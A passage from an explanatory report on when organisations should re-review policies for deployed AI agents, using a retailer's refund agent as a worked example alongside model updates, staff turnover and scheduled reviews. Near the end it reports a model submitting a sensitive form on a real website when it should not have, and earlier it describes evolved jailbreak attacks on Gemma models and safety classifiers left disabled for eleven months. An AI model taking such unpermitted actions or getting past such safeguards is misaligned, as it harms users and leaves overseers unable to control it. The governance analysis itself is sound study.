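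*Recursive Governance* goes further and proposes suspending an agent as soon as its model changes, until the agent passes its tests again. A working version pin makes this unnecessary because the old version keeps running. If an unannounced change has already reached the refund agent, suspending it would leave clerks to handle 2,000 requests a week. Lowering the refund limit for two days while the tests run is probably a better first response.

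### Rerun a fixed set of tests

In regression testing, engineers run the same cases on each version to see whether anything has stopped working. The retailer can build its set of cases from past requests where it later learned whether the claim was true.

The set has to be larger than most people would guess. Suppose the current model wrongly approves 2% of requests and the retailer wants to notice if a new one wrongly approves 5%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the two are equally good (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of catching a real rise of this size (the power). The number of cases needed for each version is roughly:

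(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.05 − 0.02)² ≈ 585

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The middle bracket measures how much the two results would vary by chance, and the last bracket is the size of the rise. A slightly more exact formula gives 588, so the retailer needs about 590 cases per version. If someone takes three minutes to find the right answer to each case, building the set takes about 30 hours, but the retailer can reuse it.

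Detecting a smaller rise takes far more cases. For a rise from 2% to 2.5%, the limit of the retailer's margin, the same formula gives about 13,800 cases per version, or seven weeks of requests.

A single average score can also hide a failure. Chishti and colleagues suggest sorting tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause, setting a separate pass mark for each kind, and holding back an update that misses any of them. They tried this by hand on seven Claude models with 25 programming prompts. Database and login code stayed fairly stable across the models, while tasks with a strict output format often broke. The trial was small, the pass marks were guesses, and some prompts passed on one run and failed on the next, so each case needs several runs.

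For the refund agent, one group of tests might contain requests for more than $100, which the agent must pass to a clerk. If 300 such tests produce no failures, the retailer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate for these requests is below 1%.

### Compare the versions case by case

A new model version can score better on average and still fail cases that the old one handled correctly. Researchers call these failures negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) found them throughout updates to small open models. On one set of programming problems, each old model solved between 121 and 296 problems, and its updated version failed between 17 and 40 of those. Negative flips may be less common in large commercial models.

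Sheng and Lu tried to predict the flips from signs such as the new model's confidence, but no single sign worked best across tasks and updates. A retailer therefore still needs the labelled test cases. It could also use a rough sign to pick out doubtful requests and send them to a clerk, much as Sheng and Lu tried sending doubtful questions back to the old model.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes measuring the share of cases in which the old and new versions choose different outcomes, such as approving a refund or passing it on. A high share is not necessarily bad, since the new version may be correcting old mistakes, but reviewers can focus on the cases that changed. If 4% of 590 cases change, they read about 24 cases instead of all 590.

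Running both versions on the same cases can also reduce the number needed. If the new model repeats all the old model's mistakes and makes three more per hundred cases, about 260 cases are enough to detect the increase. If it makes a completely different set of mistakes, using the same cases doesn't reduce the number needed.

### Release to a small share of traffic

Next, the retailer sends 5% of real requests, or 100 a week, to the new version while the old one handles the rest. Even if the new version's error rate has risen to 5% and each error costs the full $100 limit, the retailer loses about $500 a week, compared with $10,000 if the new version handled every request.

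At that pace the retailer would wait nearly six weeks for 590 cases, so a small release is a slow way to measure an error rate, but it is better for finding problems that nobody wrote a test for. After its Claude Code problems, Anthropic adopted gradual rollouts and waiting periods for any change that might make the product less capable. In several weeks of testing, it had found no harm from the instruction to keep answers short, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one measure.

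A clerk should check all 100 requests in the first week rather than rely on customer ratings, which would reward the wrong behaviour. The retailer also needs to be able to switch back to the old version within minutes, which is possible only while the supplier still offers it.

### Decide whether the policy needs a re-review

European rules for model developers contain a test that helps with this decision. Under the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, a developer can do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It need not bring in independent outside evaluators, for instance. For each severe risk, Appendix 2.2 sets three conditions:

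- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible error or small gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk.
- No known difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably increase the risk by a material amount.

The reference model must have passed a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code's publication. The first option seems to prevent a chain of comparisons like the one behind the ASR hip. The second allows older models that may never have had such an assessment, provided the developer knows them well and has no other reason to think them unsafe. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

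The retailer can't copy the test exactly. The Code expects a developer to know the reference model's design and safeguards, and the retailer knows neither. The retailer would also need to reverse the benchmark condition. The Code treats higher scores as a warning because a more able model could help someone build a weapon, but for a refund agent the concern is lower scores, since a less able model would probably catch fewer false claims.

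The retailer already needs a fixed reference for its own changes, and it can use the version approved in the last full re-review for model updates too. It can also borrow from the Code, which treats a lack of evidence as a reason for caution and tells developers to add "a sufficiently wide safety margin" when measurements are uncertain. Suppose the new model wrongly approves 12 of 590 test cases, or about 2%. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.3%, which would lose the retailer $6,600 a week. The retailer could add a margin by cutting the refund limit to $75 until it has more results, which would keep the expected weekly loss just under $5,000 even at 3.3%.

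The Code also requires developers to run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life. These can be automated and needn't meet the standards of a full assessment. Developers can define the trigger points by time, computing power, number of users or access to new tools. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists two: the release of an updated model, and a reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. The results help OpenAI decide whether to add safeguards or update its formal report on the model. The Code says that developers "will" run these evaluations, but OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" do so.

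This two-stage design suits a deployer well. The retailer would run the light test on every version and use the result to choose the review:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| No group of tests is worse, and nothing in the release notes affects refunds | Adopt the version; record its name and results in the policy |
| One group is worse | Keep the old version; re-examine the claim that those tests support |
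| The model can do something new that affects refunds, or several groups are worse | Hold a full re-review before adopting it |

IMDA's advice to give every model update a full governance review is safer if the retailer's tests are poor.

### New weaknesses that old tests miss

A fixed test set covers only the failures its designers thought of. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) evolved attacks against four generations of Google's open Gemma models. Attacks that worked on one generation worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. A developer that tested each new model with the last model's attacks would have seen nearly all of them fail. Yet new attacks succeeded more often against Gemma 3 (33.7%) than against Gemma 2 (19.0%), although three runs per model are too few to be sure of that ranking.

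New abilities cause a similar problem. A more capable model might combine store credit with a $100 refund to give a customer the $300 they asked for. If the old model never did this, the retailer had no reason to test for it.

RADE recommends a second set of fresh cases for each update, which the retailer could draw from the previous month's requests. The retailer should also run these cases on the old version while it is still available, so that it can compare the scores. The colleague who tries to get bad refunds past the agent should try again with each new version. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI also supplements its automated tests with expert "deep dives", which check that the quick evaluations measure the right things.

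The choice of versions to compare also matters. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) tracked how often AI-written code works but is insecure. In three model families, this became more common in the middle versions and then less common. Comparing only the first and last versions would have suggested steady improvement and missed the worse code that customers got from the middle versions.

### Pins that expire and releases that pile up

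Pinning a model version only postpones the decision about changing models. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a case study of a commercial question-answering system, reports that model retirements have forced a move to a new model roughly every 12 months, with little time to make it. According to *Prompt Migration* (2025), the first such move at Tursio, a software company, took a couple of months because prompts that worked on the old model failed on the new one. A structured method later cut this to a couple of weeks.

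The retailer should therefore start a review on the day it receives a retirement notice. If it waits until the last week, it will have to choose between an untested model and no agent at all. Two months' notice is a reasonable minimum to ask for in the contract, at least for the first move. Staying on an old version until the end also means going without any safety improvements in newer ones.

Frequent releases, however, make it harder to review every version in full. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated evaluations to keep up. A deployer with several suppliers has to handle releases from all of them. The retailer can skip versions it doesn't need, but each skipped version makes the next comparison larger and leaves less time before the pinned version expires. For one refund agent, the retailer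 could probably manage two updates a year if it ran a light test on each and did a full re-review only when a test failed. A company with 50 agents would need to share test sets between agents and run them automatically, and would still need people who know each agent well enough to read the cases that changed.

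## Staff departures and reorganisations

A retailer that pins its model and refuses every change request can still have an outdated policy, because the people who run the agent change jobs. No supplier sends a notice of staff changes, and IMDA's examples of review triggers don't include them. The retailer has to decide for itself which departures matter and what to check after one.

### What leaves with a person

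When the head of customer service leaves, no one may be responsible for the refund agent. The supplier then sends notice of the model's retirement to an email address that no one reads. A clerk who spots something odd doesn't know whom to tell, and nobody is sure who is allowed to stop the agent.

Unwritten knowledge is also lost when staff leave. The former head of customer service may have known that the finance director accepted the $100 limit only because of the clerk's weekly check. A successor who sees no connection between the two could easily cut the check in a busy month.

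Some safeguards also depend on a skilled person or a fully staffed team. If the clerk who does the weekly check leaves, a replacement can complete 50 checks and log every one without recognising a false claim. The retailer's assumption table triggers a review when checks are missed, but not when they are done badly.

### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. According to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the investigation report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), operators overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while restarting a unit. About 15 minutes before the explosions, a faulty instrument showed roughly 8 feet of liquid in the tower when the true level was 158 feet.

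BP's guideline called for experienced staff at every startup. That morning, one operator was handling the startup while also controlling three units, a job that took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift even when the units were running normally. The supervisor left for a family medical emergency, and nobody with experience of the unit took over. Two technicians with that experience were working elsewhere in the refinery.

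BP had reviewed this staffing twice. In 1999 it merged two control-room jobs into one, and a change review recommended a second operator for startups. In 2001, when a third unit was added to the same job, another review repeated the advice and suggested assigning a supervisor as well. Managers brought in a second operator only for certain steps. The action on supervisors was due in December 2001 and was still open when the CSB published its report in 2007. Both changes had triggered a review, but nobody had required them to wait for its conclusions.

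Leadership changes got less scrutiny. The refinery had had nine managers since 1997, five of them between 2001 and 2003. BP's policy required managers to control the safety effects of organisational changes, but they mostly discussed the effects informally instead of doing the formal review.

The CSB concluded that badly managed mergers, leadership changes and budget cuts had greatly increased the risk of a catastrophe. But the refinery also had broken instruments and old equipment, and the operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row, so we can't tell from this case how much turnover contributed. We also can't compare it with refineries that changed managers just as often but didn't explode, because investigators don't write reports on them.

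A 2018 study of California nursing homes by Yaa Akosa Antwi and John Bowblis, published in the American Journal of Health Economics, came closer to isolating the effect of turnover. Nurses may leave because a home is bad, so a simple comparison can't establish whether turnover or poor care came first. The study therefore used changes in unemployment, since fewer nurses quit when jobs are scarce. A rise of ten percentage points in nurse turnover led to 2.2 more deficiencies per annual inspection, an increase of about 19%. The method assumes that unemployment affects care only through turnover, which is debatable because a recession can also reduce a home's budget. The 19% figure also can't be used to estimate the effect for AI agents, because nurses care for residents every day, while an agent's owner may not look at it for weeks.

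### How hazardous industries review a reorganisation

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has found that companies often control organisational changes less thoroughly than changes to equipment. HSE's 2003 guidance, *Organisational change and major accident hazards*, cites a 1992 fire at the chemical company Hickson & Welch that killed five employees during the cleaning of a vessel. After a reorganisation, inexperienced team leaders who reported to an overworked manager had organised the cleaning.

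HSE recommends mapping tasks from the old organisation to the new one, starting with a list of everyone the change affects and everything each of them does, including paperwork, emergency duties and jobs outside their normal role. The mapping then shows which tasks have no one to do them, who needs training and who has too much to do. HSE warns that informal knowledge is easy to lose at this point and can be captured by talking to the people who have it.

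The other check is to walk through a realistic emergency with the new staffing. The retailer should test whether its clerks could handle all refunds after a breach of the limit, as its fallback requires. At five minutes each, 2,000 requests a week would take about 167 hours, which is more than four full-time clerks can cover. If the retailer has let clerks go because the agent does their work, it no longer has a fallback, even though nobody has edited the policy.

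HSE also advises companies to finish the necessary actions before they cut staff, which BP did not do. It recommends another review later, because some effects take six months to a year to appear.

### Whether the rules cover staff changes

British nuclear operators must control any change to their structure or resources that may affect safety. The duty is less clear for American chemical plants, because the US rule for hazardous chemical processes, 29 CFR 1910.119, does not list staff among the changes to manage. The US Chemical Safety Board cites a 2002 survey in which only 44% of chemical processing companies covered organisational change in their change reviews.

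After Texas City, CSB asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the rule, to extend it to reorganisations, staffing changes and budget cuts. OSHA replied that the rule already covered them whenever they affected something on the list. Fairfax (2009), in *Management of Organizational Change*, explained this to OSHA's inspectors. If a plant cuts the number of operators, those who remain may be unable to follow the existing procedures, so the employer must hold a review. The employer doesn't need to hold one for a change among corporate staff whose duties are unrelated to operations or maintenance.

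That distinction is sensible, but CSB still rated the response unacceptable. According to CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013), a memo is less permanent than a rule, and a company might win an appeal by arguing that the rule did not give it fair warning. OSHA later became open to clearer wording. Haynes Boone's *OSHA issues notice of potential changes to process safety management* lists organisational change among the amendments the agency was considering in August 2022.

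The EU's code of practice for AI developers has a similar gap. Measure 1.3 requires a developer to reassess its framework if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to it, has been or will be "materially undermined". The examples cover development methods, incidents and changed risks, but not staff. The general wording probably does cover the loss of a team that carries out the framework, since the company can't adhere to the framework if no one is left to carry it out. But the company decides what counts as material, and people in the middle of a reorganisation are badly placed to judge that. A deployer writing its own triggers can avoid the problem by naming the roles whose loss requires a review.

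### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. According to the report, senior staff in separate teams took over areas such as biological and cyber risk, and OpenAI described the move as streamlining before its stock market listing.

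OpenAI replied on 18 August, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for having repeated the original claim and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin (2026) added the company's denial to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* on 18 August. Constantin considered the division of work among senior staff undisputed.

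Outsiders can't tell whether the team still exists. Even on the milder account, it had lost its leader, and Engadget reports that the previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, had also left recently. Those two changes alone would justify checking who now decides that a model has reached the Critical level, and who would notice a risk that falls between two specialists' areas. OpenAI announced changes to its Preparedness Framework on the day of the denial, but for other reasons.

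A trigger worded as "a person named in the framework changes" would have left much less to argue about than "the company disbands a safety team", which would have led to an argument about the word "disbands".

### Agents without owners

Security rules on employee departures mainly protect the organisation from the person leaving. SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that the US standards institute NIST publishes for federal agencies, requires an organisation to disable a leaver's access within a set time and to keep access to the systems that person controlled. When someone changes jobs internally, the organisation must check whether they still need their old access. For systems above the lowest risk level, it must disable accounts that no longer belong to anyone.

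If the refund agent runs on the head of customer service's own account, it stops on the day the IT department closes that account, and clerks suddenly have to handle 2,000 requests a week. The retailer would notice this within hours. Giving the agent its own account is more secure, but the agent then keeps running after the head leaves. A checklist of the leaver's access may not include it, so the retailer might not notice for months that the agent has no owner.

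AWS's *Agent lifecycle and deployment processes* lists a build-up of agents without owners as a common problem and warns that incident response stalls when nobody knows who is accountable. The warning is plausible, but AWS sells a registry for agents and gives no figures, so the paper doesn't establish how many agents lack an owner.

The retailer can easily fix this by adding a step to the leaver's checklist to search the list of agents for the person's name. IT can then close the account at once, and a backup owner takes over the agent the same day. The personnel department should run the same search when someone changes jobs internally. That case is easier to miss because the old owner still works there and still answers emails about the agent, though more slowly over time.

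### Which departures should count

Staff leave often, so a full re-review after every departure would take a lot of time. In a customer service department that has 40 staff and loses 30% of them a year, the owner and the approver would spend 12 working days a year on re-reviews, mostly because of people who had never dealt with the agent.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does not require nuclear sites to carry out a change review for a like-for-like replacement of a post holder (*Organisational change*, 2024). A review is necessary if several changes affect the same area, or if a replacement changes responsibilities. ONR also suggests a review when a post stays empty for a long time, and warns operators against splitting a big reorganisation into small changes that each look harmless.

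The exemption for like-for-like replacements is safe only because a separate licence condition requires nuclear operators to fill these posts with qualified and experienced people. The retailer has no such requirement, so it needs its own short test for newcomers.

It also needs a list of the jobs that affect safety. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025) describes a register of every post that affects nuclear safety, with the number of people each one needs, the number in post, any weakness and the remedy. In its example, the safety manager is about to retire, one engineer has no immediate successor, and the remedy listed for both is "None – action needed". A register like this lets an organisation act before someone leaves.

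For the refund agent, four roles are probably enough:

| Role | What depends on this person | What happens when the person changes |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The safeguards keep running and the policy stays accurate | Handover test before taking over |
| Approver | The retailer accepts a risk only after someone has thought about it | Handover test, then a new decision on the policy |
| Clerk who does the weekly check | Someone recognises a bad approval | The newcomer judges 20 past decisions with known answers |
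| Engineer who maintains the refund limit | The limit works, and someone can stop the agent | The newcomer shows that they can do both |

Other departures matter only if they leave too few staff, so the retailer can add a trigger for when fewer than five clerks can process refunds by hand. ONR instead assumes that any post may affect safety until someone shows otherwise. That is right for a reactor, but the retailer's mistakes only cost money, and it can add a fifth role later if it finds it has missed one.

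A policy should get a full re-review if its owner and approver leave within a few months of each other, since nobody would then remember why it was written as it was. It should also get one if a reorganisation splits the owner's job between two people, because each may assume the other is watching the agent.

### A handover test for the owner and the approver

Suppose the head of customer service gives four weeks' notice. The successor takes the test in the final week, while the predecessor is still there to fill the gaps. It has four parts:

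1. Using only the written policy, the successor names each safeguard, the person who runs it and the place where its records are.
2. In a test account, the successor stops the agent and sends its requests to the clerks within ten minutes.
3. The successor decides which of five events need a review: two refunds on one order that total $160, a notice that the supplier will retire the model, a week with only 30 checks, one blocked refund of $130, and a rude message from a customer. The first three do.
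4. The predecessor lists whatever the policy left out, and the successor adds it.

A successor may give a wrong answer because the policy is out of date. Suppose they don't mention the daily refund total for each order, which the payments team began to check after the coat incident. If the policy still describes only the limit on single payments, any other newcomer would have made the same mistake.

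The approver's test assesses the new finance director's judgement. The director receives a request for a change that would add $200 a week to the expected loss, with a note calling the increase minimal. The change log shows that five earlier increases of the same size have already used up the margin, so the right answer is to refuse the request or order a full re-review.

The finance director then explains in their own words why the retailer accepts these losses, and decides whether to keep, change or suspend the policy. They may well disagree with their predecessor. A director who would accept losses of only $2,000 a week could cut the refund limit to $50, assuming the number of requests and the error rate stayed the same.

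Some people leave without notice, as the Texas City supervisor did. The backup owner then takes the test using only the documents, and a re-review within the week covers every question they can't answer. If the retailer still has no permanent owner after a month, it could lower the refund limit until it finds one.

If each of the four roles changes hands every two years, the retailer runs two tests a year. Each test takes two people two hours, so the total is one working day a year, compared with 12 for reviewing every departure. The tasks and time limits are guesses, and the retailer should make them harder if everyone passes and problems still follow. Repeating the first part after six months would catch a new owner who knew about the safeguards in the first week but has since let one lapse.

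None of this detects a loss of skill among people who stay. HSE's *Why is organisational change an issue?* points out that even an apparently static organisation can change, for example as its workforce ages. Clerks who haven't processed a refund by hand for 18 months will be slower at it and easier to fool, but personnel records won't show this. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum therefore recommends checking the register at least once a year, whether or not anyone has left, and some nuclear operators check it every quarter.

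## Scheduled review: intervals in force and what they catch

A scheduled review can catch gradual changes, such as clerks getting slower at processing refunds by hand, because it happens even if no one has noticed them. Laws and AI companies set widely different intervals, from three months to three years.

### What a fixed date finds

Suppose the refund agent's error rate has risen gradually from 2% to 2.7%. The expected loss is now $5,400 a week, which is more than the retailer will tolerate. The weekly check of 50 decisions would find four or more wrong approvals two or three times a year instead of about once, and the internal auditor would probably attribute the extra alarms to chance. An annual reviewer can pool the 2,600 decisions checked over the year, which should include about 70 wrong approvals at an error rate of 2.7%, compared with 52 at 2%. If the true rate were still 2%, a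 total of 70 or more would occur only about 1% of the time.

This works only if the clerk recognises a wrong approval, so the reviewer should also compare a sample of approved refunds with the warehouse's record of returned items. That is too much work every week, but reasonable once a year.

A fixed date also makes someone read the whole policy at once. Anthropic revises its rules for customers every year, and its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes the latest revision. Existing restrictions on networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites were spread across four places, under elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation, and the revision combined them in one section. Each rule presumably made sense where someone first put it, and adding one rule would not have prompted anyone to reread the rest. Claude had also taken on longer and more independent work during the year, so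 the revision added examples of how the old rules apply to that work.

Other relevant changes happen outside the organisation. OpenAI's list of things to consider in its yearly framework assessment includes changes in the law, new kinds of safeguard and new industry standards, none of which would prompt an incident report.

A review can find failures that nobody reported. After the first year of its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) checked how closely it had followed the text and found four shortfalls. It had finished one round of evaluations late, and it had replaced some test tasks without updating the policy that named them. Some evaluations left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, the tests were not designed to provide the safety margin that the policy described.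 Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. Companies tend to judge their own lapses leniently, but without the check Anthropic might not have known about these.

### Eleven months without a filter

Scheduled reviews can miss unreported failures too. Anthropic uses programs called classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), these classifiers did not run on the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025, when it first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the models through those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often poorly.

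A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no alert could reach a reviewer. A check for missing records might have caught this, since 50,000 people had apparently triggered no alerts in months.

In February 2026, about nine months into the gap, Anthropic published its first Risk Report, a regular account of the dangers its models pose and the safeguards against them. That report missed the gap. The second report, published on 14 August, disclosed it and downgraded the safety verdict Anthropic had given itself in February. By then, Anthropic had used one of its models to search every message people sent in the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest were deliberate attempts to test the models.

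It is unclear how Anthropic found the gap, so the case doesn't show whether scheduled or event-triggered review works better. It does suggest that a scheduled review should test the safeguards directly, because a written description shows only what staff believe is running. A reviewer who sends one forbidden request through every platform will find out what is actually running, probably within a day. At the retailer, the annual reviewer should try to get a $130 refund through every route the agent can use to pay, especially any route added since the last review.

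### The intervals in force

The table compares the main rules for AI developers with California's rules on privacy risk assessments, which apply to many more businesses.

| Rule | What the organisation reviews | Longest interval | What requires an earlier review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, Measure 1.3 | The developer's framework | 12 months | Reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework or the developer's adherence to it |
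| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | The framework | 12 months | Factors that the legal department considers |
| The same | Whether to update the reports on its most capable models | 6 months | Reasonable grounds to believe that a model's risks are no longer acceptable (EU only) |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) | The risks of its models, in a Risk Report | 6 months | A significantly more capable or riskier model |
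| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | The framework | "Periodically" | No fixed list for the framework itself |
| California's SB 53 | The developer's framework | 1 year | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The developer's framework | 1 year | None |
| California's privacy regulations | The risk assessment for a use of personal data | 3 years | A material change, within 45 days |

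An organisation can calculate a review interval from how quickly its policies go out of date, but most of the intervals in force look like round numbers that someone found reasonable.

Measure 1.3 requires the developer to assess its framework by a set date or when a trigger occurs, whichever comes first. The developer must check whether the framework suits the risks it expects over the next 12 months, and whether it has followed the framework since the last assessment. The second check would have revealed Anthropic's four shortfalls. The Code counts the 12 months from the day the developer puts a model on the market, which is a different starting point from OpenAI's.

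OpenAI's six-monthly check is weaker than it looks in the table. Every six months, OpenAI will decide whether to update its report on a model, but it will not consider an update necessary in three cases: the model's capabilities have not materially changed, a more capable model is due within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The Code contains nearly the same exceptions, but its first one applies only if capabilities have not changed at all. The word "materially" lets OpenAI skip an update after changes it considers small. The exception for an imminent release is sensible if the release happens on time, but if it slips by three months, customers keep using a model whose report has gone nine months without an update.

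Google commits to reviewing its framework "periodically", which sets no deadline. California's SB 53 probably gives it a yearly one anyway, because the law requires every large frontier developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. New York's yearly review requirement closely follows California's.

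Neither state law requires a company to publicly disclose a yearly review that changes nothing. An outsider who sees the same framework two years in a row therefore can't tell whether the company reviewed it or skipped the review. There is also no record of compliance yet, because the first yearly reviews under SB 53 are due around the start of 2027.

California's privacy regulations have by far the longest review interval, but also the most exact trigger. A business must review its risk assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change, which includes anything that makes a safeguard less effective. The regulations cover uses of personal data that the state considers risky, such as automated decisions about jobs or loans, so they may well not apply to the refund agent. If they did, the loss of the clerk's weekly check would probably count as a material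 change, even though nobody had changed the agent.

The 45 days run from the change, whereas deadlines for reporting incidents usually run from when someone discovers the incident. A business that discovers a change on day 60 is already late, which gives it a reason to look for changes. But 45 days is a long time for an agent that acts thousands of times a week. The refund agent would handle nearly 13,000 requests before the update was due.

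### How Anthropic's Risk Reports work

Anthropic has the shortest reporting interval in the table and describes the contents of its reports in more detail than the other companies do. It publishes a new report every three to six months, covering every publicly available model and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automating research than the models in earlier reports.

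In each report, Anthropic must also describe noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from the previous report's account of them. If it started using a risky model internally between reports, it must explain how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given what it has learned since. A fixed date is useful here because few people revisit a decision that has caused no trouble.

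In two cases Anthropic must publish an analysis of a model without waiting for the next Risk Report. One is the public release of a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The other is a finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those models, after which Anthropic has 30 days to publish. Discovering that a safeguard does not work is not one of these cases, and the policy generally leaves changes in safeguards to the next Risk Report. The public learned about the missing filters in August, after they had been restored in April.

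Anthropic's experts draft the report, other staff look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether to go ahead. The board and the company's oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, are told afterwards. They must explicitly approve the decision only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. So the chief executive is usually one of two people who decide whether the company's own risk assessment is good enough. The retailer's finance director is in a similar position, but with far less at stake.

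Anthropic met its first deadline. The duty to publish Risk Reports took effect on 24 February 2026, and the August report came ten days before the six-month limit counted from that date. On 8 July, however, five weeks before publication, Anthropic had changed the policy so that a report could describe the company as it stood up to 30 days earlier. The August report used all 30 days, covering the period to 15 July. Anthropic's reason, which is plausible but also convenient, was that staff could be more thorough if they did not have to work in very recent changes at short notice.

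The change makes the information in the reports slightly older when they come out. If the next one appears on the last permitted day, 14 February 2027, the public might wait seven months to read about something that changed on 16 July. Anthropic has started to report on model behaviour more often than the regular cycle requires. As part of that effort, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

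### Three days late

The first version of Anthropic's policy required evaluations every three months. In 2024, the company finished one round three days late. According to Anthropic, the extra days improved the evaluations by letting its teams get better at drawing out what the model could do. The next version of the policy lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

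According to the policy's changelog, the broader reason was that the three-month cycle had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive tests and better methods. Outsiders can easily overlook this drawback of scheduled review, because it is much easier for them to see that a company was three days late than that it tested a model badly. So a company that cares about its reputation will be tempted to finish a poor evaluation on time.

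A sceptic would answer that Anthropic missed a three-month deadline by about 3% and then doubled the interval to six months. After that change, a model that gained a dangerous ability just after an evaluation could go about six months before the next one, rather than three. Anthropic did keep a second condition, which requires a new assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of how much computing and efficiency went into training. That would catch a large new training run, but it would be less likely to catch steady improvement in the tools and prompts around an existing model, which is what the time limit was for.

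Anthropic could have kept a short test every three months and done the full evaluation every six. The EU's Code later took this approach with its lighter-touch evaluations. For the refund agent, the retailer might rerun the 590 test cases every quarter and save the warehouse comparison for the annual review.

Still, the deadline did some good. Because Anthropic had promised a date rather than a "periodic" evaluation, it could tell that it was three days late, and it had to explain why it changed the rule.

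### What prompted eight new versions

Anthropic has changed the policy itself eight times since September 2023. The table lists the main changes and any reasons the company gave.

| Version | Date | Days since the last version | Main change or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | A year's experience; more flexible rules and a longer evaluation interval |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | Clarified which abilities require more than the existing safeguards |
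| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Excluded two kinds of insider from the threats that a security standard must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | Readers had found unclear wording |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | Gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more say over outside review |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
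| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | Further discussion of the threshold for automated research; growth of the company |

Version 3.4 was still the current one on 2 December 2026, 147 days later, according to Anthropic (2026).

Anthropic does not attribute any of the eight versions to a review date. A rule requiring a new version every 12 months would have brought forward only version 2.0, by 26 days. This suggests that a company actively working on its policy has little need of an annual deadline, which matters more for a company that has stopped.

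The number of versions is a poor measure of how carefully anyone is watching, though. Four of the eight appeared within 134 days of the rewrite and largely repaired text that Anthropic had just written. In version 3.0, for example, a threshold referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean twice as much progress in AI or twice as much output from each researcher. Anthropic had meant the first. In version 3.4, it revised the threshold again and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

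The timing of version 2.2 suggests that an upcoming release can also prompt a change. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month that it first released models under the matching set of safeguards. The company argued that the insiders it excluded from the standard added little to the risks the standard was meant to address. That may be right, but a developer that reviews a requirement just before having to meet it has an obvious incentive to find it too strict.

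A review can loosen a policy as well as tighten it, so scheduling reviews does not guarantee a stricter policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Version 3.0 separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace. Anthropic (2026) says the rewrite reflects what it learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years.

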